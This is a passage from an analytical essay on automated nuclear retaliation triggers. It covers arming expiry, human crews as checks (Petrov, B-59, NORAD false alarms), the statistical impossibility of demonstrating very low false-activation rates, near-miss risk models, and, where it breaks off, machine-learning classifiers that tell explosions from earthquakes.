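A modern American proposal faces the same problem. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a president who receives a missile warning could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. The president would not have to decide within minutes, and the order would still stand if the president died. The paper acknowledges that an enemy might defeat this arrangement by faking a warning on several systems and then cutting communications so that the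 cancellation can't get through. It argues that the delay leaves time to find another way to send the cancellation, and that some route should still work if there has been no nuclear attack. This argument is fairly good for an equipment fault but weaker for an enemy who has prepared to jam the alternatives.

Designers could make arming expire by itself. The leaders would renew it regularly, and the trigger would turn itself off when renewals stopped. Arming must last long enough for the trigger to respond if the leaders die just before a renewal. If they renew every $r$ hours and the trigger waits for $T$ hours of silence, each renewal has to last at least

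$$E = r + T$$

With renewals every 12 hours and a four-hour silence limit, each renewal must last at least 16 hours. If the lines failed while the leaders were alive, the trigger would meet its silence condition after four hours and turn itself off between four and 16 hours after the failure. The period in which a false reading of nuclear explosions could complete the trigger condition would therefore last at most 12 hours, and six on average. Without an expiry date, the danger would last until someone repaired the line.

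An enemy who knew the expiry period could sabotage the lines, wait 16 hours and attack an unarmed system. Longer renewal periods would make this harder but would extend the dangerous period after an ordinary failure. Even so, any proposal in which arming lasts until someone cancels it should include a justification for that choice.

### What a crew could check for itself

A crew in the launch chain reduces false activations only if it can learn something the machine does not already take into account. A crew that sees only a panel showing explosions and dead communication lines has the same evidence as the trigger. If crew members just carry out mechanical steps when a light comes on, they do not check the trigger's decision.

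A better-equipped crew could learn a good deal by listening to ordinary radio stations at home and abroad, telephoning a nearby town or garrison, looking at raw sensor records, or sending someone outside. Its members might also know that a cable was under repair or that one detector often failed. British submarine captains reportedly treat BBC radio broadcasts as one sign that their country still exists.

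Such checks would work well after many false activations, because most of the country would be unharmed. Music on a Moscow radio station, for example, is strong evidence that Moscow has not been destroyed. But if designers have buried the crew's post deep and cut it off from outside networks so that an enemy cannot deceive or hack it, the crew may be unable to receive anything that would reveal the mistake.

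Designers could add some of these sources to the machine's inputs, but a person is better at following up a clue that nobody anticipated, such as a farmer answering the telephone and asking why the army is calling.

### Petrov and the mistaken alert order

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a human check that worked. On the night of September 26, 1983, he was in charge of the command center for the Soviet early-warning satellites when the computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. The crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the satellite pictures, which the operators could examine themselves, did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. A commission later found that the software had misinterpreted the signal in difficult lighting.

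Podvig draws three further reasons from Petrov's account. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense year, he expected a real one to involve many more missiles, and he knew the system gave false alarms. It had formally entered service only nine months earlier, and its reliability was still in doubt.

Podvig considers the danger of the incident somewhat exaggerated. The alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, and several higher command centers would have assessed it whatever Petrov said. He thinks they would probably have recognized it as false. If they had not, the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command, which launches nothing. But Bruce Blair believed that if leaders had been told an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide, they would have retaliated.

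Podvig's view fits the known Soviet procedure better, although armscontrol.ru describes launch authority at the time as unclear. Even on his view, the preliminary command would have mattered for a retaliation trigger, because it would also have given a reserve command post advance authorization. Petrov's report may therefore have helped prevent a mistaken arming, an earlier and less dangerous error than a mistaken launch.

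In the mid-1970s, a technical malfunction sent the command centers of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. Podvig, citing Yarynich, reports that only one of about thirty centers obeyed. People at the others recognized that the order was a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

This is encouraging, since about 97% of the centers made the right decision. But the order concerned an alert and not a launch, and it seems to have arrived in quiet times, when the officers had no other reason to expect war. They could probably also call a neighboring center or their superiors. And one center did obey. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten isolated posts could launch by itself, and that each had a 1 in 30 chance of wrongly obeying, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would launch is

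$$1 - \left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^{10} \approx 29\%$$

Requiring two posts to agree would reduce this risk, but posts that received the same false readings would not judge them independently.

### Judgment after explosions and silence

The conditions that helped Petrov would mostly be missing for the crew of an armed trigger.

| What helped Petrov | Would the crew of an armed trigger have it? |
|---|---|
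| No reason to expect an attack that night | No, the leaders armed the system because they feared one |
| Too few missiles for a real attack | Perhaps, but an attack on the leadership might also be small |
| Known faults in a new system | Only if the crew has seen the trigger make mistakes |
| Pictures that did not confirm the alarm | Only if the crew can see raw sensor data |
| Superiors who could also assess the alarm | No, the lines are silent |

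Context can mislead a crew as much as it helped Petrov reach the right conclusion. Podvig notes that Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which made it easier for them to dismiss alarms that came without either. The same expectation would make an alarm during a crisis or conventional war more believable. The pilots at Volk Field reasoned correctly from what they knew about the crisis, but wrongly concluded that war had started.

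A careful crew could dismiss its panel's readings in peacetime and believe the same readings in a crisis, even if a fault had produced them both times. Suppose, for illustration, that the readings are 100 times as likely after a real attack as without one. If the crew thought beforehand that the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 100,000, the readings should raise its estimate to about 1 in 1,000. If the crisis had already raised its estimate to 1 in 50, the same readings should raise it to about 2 in 3.

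Crews may also trust their equipment too much. Falcone and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency of operators to overestimate a system's accuracy. Because nuclear attacks are so rare, a warning system that always reports no attack is right nearly all the time, and its operators come to trust it. They would trust a retaliation trigger that had been silent for 20 years for the same reason, even if it had never been tested on a hard case. Frequent false alarms would keep a crew skeptical, but that crew might also ignore a warning of a real attack.

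American officials have relied on people as a final safeguard. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) covers false alerts caused by test software and a faulty chip. Afterwards, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more such errors and to keep relying on "the human element". But by Robert Gates's account of the November 1979 alert, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200, and was convinced that the United States had to strike back. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, his assistant reported that other warning systems showed no launches.

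NORAD officers, who could compare several systems, later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. The safeguard worked because people with access to other sensors could reach Brzezinski. An isolated crew would be in the same position but would not get the third telephone call. Sagan adds that officials might have been more nervous in a tenser period and launched bombers or worse.

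The closest historical parallel to an isolated retaliation crew is the Soviet submarine B-59. On October 27, 1962, American ships surrounded it near Cuba and dropped explosive charges to signal it to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had no contact with Moscow. *5 Cold War Close Calls* describes the captain as convinced that World War III had begun. He ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and according to David Wright, a second officer agreed. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine force who happened to be aboard, refused, and the crew did not fire.

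The story depends heavily on one crew member's later recollection, so the details are uncertain. If it is broadly correct, a human check prevented a nuclear attack, but only after two of the three officers had reached the wrong conclusion. Wright's account also implies that the captain and one other officer would have been enough to authorize the attack if Arkhipov had been on a different submarine.

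### Crews that err, freeze or obey

Supporters of full automation can argue from these cases that people perform poorly in such systems. Radar operators at Moorestown mistook a test tape for an attack, and one Soviet command center obeyed an order that nobody had given. Even Petrov was briefly unable to act. A Sun Journal article quotes him as saying he was "in a stupor" until his sense of duty took over, and in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) he recalls that his crew was "in a state of shock" for 15 seconds. He recovered quickly, but he did not have to decide whether to kill millions of people while believing that his own family was probably dead.

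Obedience may be the most serious of these weaknesses, because militaries select and train launch crews for it. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, describes Petrov's job as alerting his superiors, so reporting an attack would have been the routine response. A commander who wants retaliation to be certain will also want a crew that does not hesitate, and may replace officers who question orders during exercises. That would weaken the crew as a check even if the formal procedure stayed the same.

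A crew's value as a check depends on the difference between how often it refuses false launches and how often it refuses genuine ones. If a crew stopped half of all launches without being able to tell which were justified, it would prevent half of the false launches and half of the genuine ones, the same result as refusing at random half the time.

A crew that could tell false activations from real ones could still greatly reduce the risk. The trigger whose false rate rises 300-fold in a crisis carries a yearly risk of 3 in 1,000 before any refusals by the crew. If the crew refused 29 of every 30 false activations, as the command centers did in the 1970s, the risk would fall to 1 in 10,000. If explosions, silence and fear of war led the crew to refuse only half, the risk would be 1.5 in 1,000, which is higher than if the same trigger were left on in peacetime with no crew.

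Designers can influence which of these figures is closer. They can give the crew outside radio receivers, raw sensor records and time to use them, and tell its members that they may refuse. David Wright relates an unverified story from the Cuban crisis in which missile crews on Okinawa received a correctly coded launch order by mistake. Captain William Bassett reportedly held back the launch partly because nobody had first announced DEFCON 1, the highest alert level. A crew can use a missing step as evidence only if the procedure includes that step and the crew knows to look for it.

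## Testing the trigger and estimating its failure rate

Whatever sensors, time limits and crews a proposal includes, someone needs a target to decide whether the remaining chance of false activation is low enough. Soviet designers set one around 1970, while working out how to command silo-based missiles during a nuclear attack. According to Podvig, they required an unauthorized launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

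Podvig learned this from a 2002 interview and gives no number. By modern estimates, an asteroid a kilometer across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, and one like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hits about once in 100 million. Astronomers knew of few such asteroids in 1970, so the designers may have had a different figure in mind. One in a million per year is a reasonable round figure for the criterion.

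The criterion doesn't quite fit a retaliation trigger, though. A launch is unauthorized if nobody entitled to order it did so. If the leaders armed a trigger and it later registered an accident as an attack, a lawyer could argue that they had authorized the launch. A state that borrowed the Soviet standard would have to say explicitly that it covers false activation.

### What a clean record shows

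Suppose that false activations happen at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of seeing none in $n$ years is $e^{-\lambda n}$. By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would leave less than a 5% chance of so clean a record. The highest rate they cannot rule out, the 95% upper bound, therefore satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

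If a system has run for n years without a false activation, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on its annual rate of false activation. Forty such years therefore show only that the rate is below about 7.5% a year. Showing that it is below one in a million a year would take about 3 million years without a false activation.

The true rate may be far below 7.5%, but forty years of records aren't enough to distinguish a good trigger from a bad one. A trigger that activates falsely once in 1,000 years on average has a 96% chance of no false activations in forty years, compared with 100% for a perfect trigger.

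A less demanding target would not help much. With the illustrative rates used earlier, a state that considered a false activation exactly as bad as a missed attack could accept one false activation per 11,000 years. It would need 33,000 years without a false activation to show that its trigger met this standard.

Arming the trigger only during crises makes the record even thinner. A trigger armed 1% of the time accumulates less than five months of armed operation in forty years. The upper bound is then 7.5 false activations per armed year, so a record with no false activations would be compatible with a 46% chance of one during a month-long crisis.

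### Why more testing does not close the gap

Engineers who build controls for aircraft and reactors have long faced the same problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would fail about once in 1.14 million years, which is close to the asteroid target. Testers running ten copies would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait about 114 years, and one failure would give them only a very rough estimate of the rate.

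Running many copies makes sense for a mass-produced computer, but testers would learn little more about false activation from ten thousand copies of a retaliation trigger than from one. The copies would all be connected to the same detectors and lines, so they would go through the same earthquakes and outages.

Testers can also repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

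Testing improves reliability more and more slowly because it finds the most frequent faults first. The remaining faults are rare, so removing one improves reliability only slightly. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with data from a command and control system. Raising the system's estimated mean time to failure by a factor of 3.7 took almost 12 times as much total testing. The paper also cites a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

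Littlewood and Strigini also work out what an observer should expect after a period $t_0$ without failure. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the system at all, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Forty years without a failure would therefore give only even odds of another forty. Designers of a real trigger would know more than this observer, but they would have to use that extra knowledge to justify a claim much stronger than even odds.

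The argument also applies to a trigger built from relays and timers. Littlewood and Strigini attribute the difficulty to design faults, which complex hardware has too. Replacing software with relays helps only if it makes the design simpler.

### No attack to learn from

Unlike an aircraft computer, which does its real job on every flight, a retaliation trigger might do its real job once or never. No country has lost its leadership to a nuclear attack, so designers have no recorded example of the combination of signals the trigger is supposed to recognize.

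Designers can study the records of atmospheric nuclear tests, but there were only about 500 tests, and the rule of three applies here as well. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of explosions, they would need about 300 explosions with no misses. The Vela 6911 satellite had recorded 12 explosions before the disputed flash of 1979. Even if it had missed none, its miss rate could still have been as high as 22% at the same confidence level.

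A full test of the trigger would require nuclear explosions over the country's own territory and the real loss of its leaders. The 1963 test-ban treaty prohibits its parties from carrying out such explosions, and no government would sacrifice its leaders for a test. Testers can feed in simulated explosions and disconnect the lines to the capital, but they must also disconnect the output, because a successful test would otherwise start a war. The complete chain from a real explosion to a real launch order has therefore never been tested.

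Upgrades also weaken the evidence accumulated about a system's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite the American Bell system's telephone switches as very reliable products that contained complex software. The switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until January 15, 1990, when a fault in recently updated software made switches in AT&T's long-distance network repeatedly reset one another. The outage lasted about nine hours, as much downtime as the limit allowed in 180 years.

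On the strictest view, the years a trigger ran without failure before a change no longer count as evidence. If its operators replaced some part every five years, it would never have more than five years of evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate would never fall below 60% a year. This is too strict for a change like a new battery. But it is hard to decide how much evidence should carry over after a software change, because engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system.

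The trigger's surroundings also change, even if nobody modifies the equipment. A trigger that worked without failure in the 1990s would still be untested in a war with long-range drones.

### Component tests, simulation and exercises

Engineers cannot test the whole trigger for long enough to establish its failure rate, so they rely partly on other evidence. The simplest comes from testing the parts. Engineers can flash lamps at the light sensors, shake the seismometers and cut the cables one at a time. Running many sensors of the same type at once also produces data quickly. If a thousand ran for ten years without a false reading, that would show that each gives a false reading less than about once in 3,300 years on average.

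Calculating the reliability of the whole from that of its parts again depends on whether the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote once a second, each failing once in a million runs. The probability that the vote fails in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 if they do not. Tests of the individual programs would give the same results in either case, so they cannot show which figure is right.

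Simulation is more promising. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, and a retaliation trigger could be one. If it makes one decision a minute, it would make about 1.6 trillion decisions in three million years. If a processor could simulate each decision in a millisecond, 1,000 processors would finish in about 18 days.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier paper and agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the software that runs the test and judges the answers is trustworthy.

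For a retaliation trigger, the bigger doubt is whether the simulated world is realistic. Programmers would have to include every kind of storm, fire, accident and war, at the right frequency and in the right combinations. If nobody thought to include a bomber carrying nuclear weapons past a warning radar, none of the 3 million simulated years would contain one. The simulation would show that the software handles the designers' list of events correctly, but would provide no evidence that the list is complete.

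Exercises have the advantage of using the real equipment and people, and they are a fairly good way to measure missed attacks. If the staff held one exercise a month for 20 years and the trigger responded correctly each time, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1.25% per exercise. That rate would be low enough for designers who would accept missing one attack in ten, provided that the simulated attacks are realistic.

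The same 20 years would show only that the chance of a false activation is less than 15% per year. Testing can therefore establish fairly well that a trigger will launch when it should, but it provides very little evidence that the trigger won't activate falsely.

### Formal proof

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input, including those no one tested. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with them in mind. A retaliation trigger is a good candidate because its central rule can be short. Engineers could prove, for example, that the program never sends a launch order unless the arming is valid, the detectors report at least four nuclear explosions, and every line has been silent for four hours.

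Proving that the trigger's software meets its specification would rule out many programming errors that tests might miss. However, it would not establish that four explosions and four hours of silence mean that an enemy has destroyed the leadership. If one four-warhead missile launched by mistake met both conditions while the president was still alive, the trigger would activate even though its software was working as specified.

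Proofs can also contain errors, and they apply to a mathematical description of the equipment, which may not match the equipment itself. A failed chip could make the machine behave in ways that the proof rules out. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that the tools for formal proof had improved, but complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

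### Starting with confidence in the design

A simple design, a formal proof and an experienced team are reasons to trust a trigger before it has run. Bayesian methods combine this prior belief with the operating record. They can give a very low failure rate, but that estimate may only reflect the assessor's initial optimism. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers who want a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only 1,000, would need to start out almost believing in the million hours.

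Conservative Bayesian methods try to limit this problem by asking the assessor for very little. In a simple version, the assessor gives only a probability $\theta$ that the trigger is perfect, meaning that it can never activate falsely. The calculation then makes the worst assumption about the other cases. If an imperfect trigger had a very high false rate, it would probably have failed already, and if it had a very low one, it would do little harm. The worst case after $n$ clean years is a rate of about $1/n$, which gives an expected rate of false activation of roughly

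$$\frac{1-\theta}{e\,\theta\,n}, \qquad e \approx 2.718$$

The table applies this to forty clean years.

| Prior confidence that the trigger is perfect | Worst-case expected rate of false activation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 99% | 1 in 11,000 a year |
| 99.99% | 1 in 1.1 million a year |

These figures are much better than 7.5% a year, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the prior. To claim that the trigger meets the asteroid standard, the assessor would have to be 99.99% sure beforehand that it was perfect.

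A good track record does not justify that much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a team's method has succeeded in all of its $n$ previous projects, an observer with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. This is about 92% after ten successes out of ten, and few teams, if any, have built even one retaliation trigger.

A separate safety lock could strengthen the argument. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes a system's real failure probability, which assessors generally won't know, from the probability their evidence can justify. It argues that, with the right architecture, they can calculate the second figure by simple arithmetic. In the usual example, a complex channel works alongside one so simple that it may be perfect. The chance that both fail is at most the chance that the complex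 channel fails multiplied by the chance that the simple one is imperfect.

Suppose, for illustration, that the main trigger activates falsely once in 1,000 years, and that a simple lock blocks every launch unless it detects a double flash. If there were only a 1% chance that the lock would let even one false activation through, the combined rate would be at most 1 in 100,000 a year. But this lock would open for a terrorist bomb or a missile launched by mistake, so assessors who counted only faults in its circuits would be far too quick to accept the 1% figure.

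### The comparison with aviation

Defenders of automated retaliation can object that this reasoning would ground every modern airliner. Civil aircraft must usually have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and nobody tests an aircraft computer for that long. If aviation regulators can accept such a figure without testing for it, a defense ministry could do the same.

The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that it allows about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But the figure as they quote it excludes software faults. The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit for software errors because no available method could support one. Regulators instead required manufacturers to follow prescribed development practices. Aviation therefore offers a precedent for accepting software without demonstrating its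 failure rate, but no alternative way to demonstrate that rate.

An aviation regulator can soon check its decision against experience. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate 30 million hours in a decade. If a particular type of failure never occurs in that time, that is enough to show that it happens less than about once in 10 million hours. After a crash, investigators can look for the cause and the authorities can ground the fleet. A retaliation trigger has only one copy and is rarely on, so it accumulates few operating hours, and its first failure might destroy the country that built it.

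Other industries are also cautious about estimated failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that it is difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

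Reliability targets have become stricter despite this caution. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor could fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than one from 20 years earlier. They saw no matching progress in the ability to show that a system met it.

The objection is right that very reliable products exist and that careful development probably helps to produce them. An untested trigger might well have a very low rate of false activation. But a government that relied on that possibility would be trusting its engineers to prevent a far larger loss than any airliner could cause, without the hours of operation that reveal mistakes in an airliner's design.

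### Tests that set off alarms

Tests can also cause false alarms. Training data caused the Soviet false alarm of January 1978. Podvig reports a similar mistake in March 1979, when operators used the trajectory of an American missile to calibrate the early-warning system and the system processed it as a real attack. Neither event activated the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

On November 9, 1979, simulated data from a software test at NORAD reached live displays at several American headquarters and appeared as a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. The data looked convincing because they were designed to resemble an attack. NORAD later built a separate facility to test software away from the live system.

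The false alarm of June 3, 1980, also began with a test message, although nobody was holding an exercise. NORAD continuously sent messages to other headquarters to check the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles detected. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and the displays showed changing numbers of incoming missiles. NORAD kept the equipment running in the same configuration to find the fault, and the equipment produced another false alarm three days later.

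NORAD then changed the messages so that they no longer resembled a report of an attack. This was sensible, but it shows a difficulty in testing a retaliation trigger. Realistic test signals can be mistaken for real ones. If testers mark the signals as a test, the trigger needs an extra step to recognize the mark, so the test no longer checks exactly what would happen in an attack.

Frequent testing can add more risk than the target allows. Suppose each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending a test signal into the live system. With monthly tests, this would happen about once every 830 years. Most of these errors would do no harm, since the trigger would usually be off and the leaders in contact. But operators have the strongest reason to test a trigger just before or during a crisis, when they are about to rely on it.

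### What near misses can estimate

Since nuclear war by mistake has never happened, researchers have tried to estimate its probability from false alarms. The best public figures come from NORAD. When a sensor indicated a possible attack, NORAD officers held a "missile display conference" to evaluate the signal. If a second type of sensor seemed to confirm the attack, they called a "threat assessment conference". A third type of conference, the "missile attack conference", would bring in the president.

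*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses counts of NORAD conferences from 1977 to 1983. In that period, NORAD held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year, 999 in all. It also held six threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years. No missile attack conference is known to have occurred in the United States.

An earlier paper by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated how likely a serious false alarm was to remain unresolved during a crisis until a leader had to decide. It did not estimate how often crises happen. Barrett and colleagues adapt its method, in which alarms arrive at random and the time to resolve one follows an exponential distribution. If resolving an alarm takes $y$ minutes on average and the leaders have $w$ minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved when time runs out is

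$$P(\text{unresolved}) = e^{-w/y}$$

At the average NORAD rate, about 12 display conferences would occur in a 30-day crisis. This estimate assumes that each alarm takes an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, the middle of the range that Barrett and colleagues use. With 20 minutes to decide, the chance that at least one alarm would still be unresolved when that time ran out would be about 4%. With only three minutes, as for a missile fired from a nearby submarine, it would be over 99%. The result therefore depends mainly on the time available, which the false-alarm counts do not measure.

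Barrett and colleagues add the chance of a crisis, most likely 2% a year, and the chance that leaders would launch in response to a serious false alarm. For outcomes that have never occurred in $n$ opportunities, they use the probability distribution

$$f(p) = (n+1)(1-p)^n$$

which has a mean of $1/(n+2)$. They count one occasion in quiet times when leaders faced a serious false alarm and did not launch, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, in which Russian radar detected a scientific launch. With $n = 1$, the mean chance of a launch is one in three. They count no such occasion during a crisis, so the mean chance is one in two.

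These numbers are very high, mostly because there is so little data. Podvig's account also makes the only case counted, the 1995 incident, less convincing. He doubts that the Russian president used his command terminal during the incident, and thinks the leaders could at most have issued the preliminary command. If he is right, they did not really decide against launching.

The preprint of the 2013 paper gives these estimates of the yearly probability of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia:

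| Assumption about quiet times | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The first range spans a factor of 350 and the second a factor of 5,000. The top of the first range is also close to the upper bound that the rule of three gives without a model. The paper assumes that current procedures date from about 1975, and applying the rule to the 37 years without a war by 2012 would put the rate below about 8% a year.

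The model also counts each false alarm as a danger, and each alarm that officers dismissed as evidence that they will dismiss the next one. Halving the assumed number of alarms therefore reduces the estimated risk by less than half. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and general trends than to exact values. Their comparisons are probably more useful than the totals. For example, the median risk falls by about two thirds if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders then have more time to decide.

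### Missile alarms and false activations

None of these estimates applies directly to a retaliation trigger, which does not look for missiles in flight. Knowing how often a sensor mistakes sunlight for a rocket plume does little to help estimate how often an earthquake will accompany a broken cable.

The role of people also differs. NORAD's officers resolved all 999 display conferences, so the counts measure how often a system that included people reached the right answer. A fully automatic trigger would have no conference. It would also wait minutes or hours for the lines to return, so the few minutes officers needed to resolve an alarm would not apply to it. The counts are also more than 40 years old.

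Some of NORAD's procedures are more relevant than its counts. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence already pointed to an attack, so one false sensor signal could be enough to produce high confidence. Blair also wrote that NORAD planned to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a positive sign of attack, much as a retaliation trigger treats silence.

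The paper's estimate for nuclear terrorism is more relevant to the trigger because it involves a real nuclear explosion. The model gives a median of about six such attacks in 10,000 years that would look to leaders like a serious attack by the other country. But this estimate also has the least data behind it. It starts from a survey in which experts guessed the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world, and multiplies their answers by several factors that Barrett and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

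A state could get better data by running its own trigger with the output disconnected and recording every time part of the trigger condition was met. Suppose the sensors wrongly registered explosions five times in ten years, and the communication lines were silent 0.1% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide about once in 2,000 years. That estimate depends on independence, but the state could check the log for whether the lines tended to fail when the sensors did. A peacetime log would not include the effects of a crisis.

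### Lowering a rate that nobody can demonstrate

Engineers cannot demonstrate, before relying on the trigger, that its rate of false activation is as low as one in a million a year, or even one in 11,000. They can still reduce the rate by rerouting a cable around a shared relay station, requiring a double flash, or making the arming expire. They can also replay a recorded earthquake and show that the old rule would have accepted it and the new one does not. Such a comparison can give good reason to believe that a change made the trigger safer, but it does not establish how safe the trigger is.

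The reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. Littlewood and Strigini do not propose a universal limit, although others have attributed one to them. They suggest two ways to proceed when the evidence falls short. A government can accept a less demanding requirement and defend it openly as a political decision about acceptable risk. Or designers can build the wider system so that safety does not depend on an extremely reliable computer, as the British nuclear guidelines did by limiting the reliability that could be claimed for software. For a retaliation trigger, the second option would mean leaving the launch decision to people who can check the evidence independently.

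Anyone who claims a rate of one false activation in a million years should be able to show what evidence supports each part of that figure. Forty years of operation without a false activation can support a claim that the rate is no higher than 7.5% a year. The claimed rate is 75,000 times lower, and the support for that difference has to come from models and judgment, including the judgment that the designers have thought of every accident that could set off the trigger.

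## Whether machine learning could recognize an attack more reliably

A fixed rule accounts only for the accidents its designers thought of. Machine learning might avoid this limit, because a learned system derives its rule from examples and can detect patterns that nobody specified.

### What a learned system could add

A threshold discards most of what a sensor measures. If a rule counts only shaking above a set level, it treats a reading just below that level as nothing at all. A learned system can use the whole recording and combine many weak clues. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten clues is three times as likely after an attack as without one. No single clue proves much, but if they are independent, all ten together are

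$$3^{10} \approx 59{,}000$$

times as likely after an attack.

The indicators would rarely be independent, but a learned system can partly allow for that. Given enough records of earthquakes, it can learn that ground shock and broken cables often occur together, and give a silent line less weight after a tremor. A simple vote among indicators can't do this. The system could also account for the weather, the time of day or a scheduled repair.

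Results from seismology support part of this case. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained on earthquakes and underground chemical explosions from four American field experiments. In regions it had trained on, the network scored a randomly chosen explosion higher than a randomly chosen earthquake 99% of the time. A standard method, which compares the strength of P and S waves, did so 87% of the time.

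Learned systems are also fast. Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, built a network that scans a full day of recordings from one station in about nine seconds. Speed matters less here than in missile warning, because a retaliation trigger has to wait for the communication lines anyway. But a learned system could use that wait to read hundreds of raw sensor records, which would be too many for a crew.

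### How a classifier learns, and what its score means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "earthquake", "explosion" and "noise". To train one, engineers collect recordings and label each with its known cause. The network computes a number $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

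Training adjusts the network's settings, step by step, to reduce the average penalty over all the examples. The penalty for each example is $-\ln p_{\text{correct}}$, where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the score the network gives the correct class. A score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. This discourages confident mistakes, but only on the examples in the training set. Engineers then measure accuracy on recordings they left out of that set.

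A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked, on similar data, that about 90% of answers with that score are correct. The score also depends on choices made in training. To curb overconfidence, Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava (2026), in *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture*, trained their three-class network toward a score of about 0.93 for the correct class instead of 1. This is sensible, but the network's top scores then partly reflect a setting its designers picked.

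The mix of training examples matters even more. Imagine a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and perfectly reliable on that mix. A score of 0.999 then means that the readings are 999 times as likely after an attack as without one. If the real chance of an attack in that hour is one in a million, the chance that this is an attack is

$$999 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.1\%$$

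The display would show 99.9%. Engineers can correct for the mix if they know how often attacks happen, but nobody does.

### Results on earthquakes and explosions

Recent classifiers do well on data that resemble their training data. Srivastava and colleagues tested theirs on 900 recordings from the Pacific Northwest, divided equally among earthquakes, quarry blasts and noise. It classified all but 22 correctly, an accuracy of 97.56%. It recognized all 300 noise recordings, although by the rule of three its true error rate on noise could be as high as 1%.

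Kharita and colleagues added a fourth class, surface events such as rockfalls and avalanches, and used about 200,000 recordings from the same region. Their best networks were right 92% to 94% of the time. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) reports 93.5% accuracy for the best of seven methods at sorting events into seven classes, including nuclear explosions.

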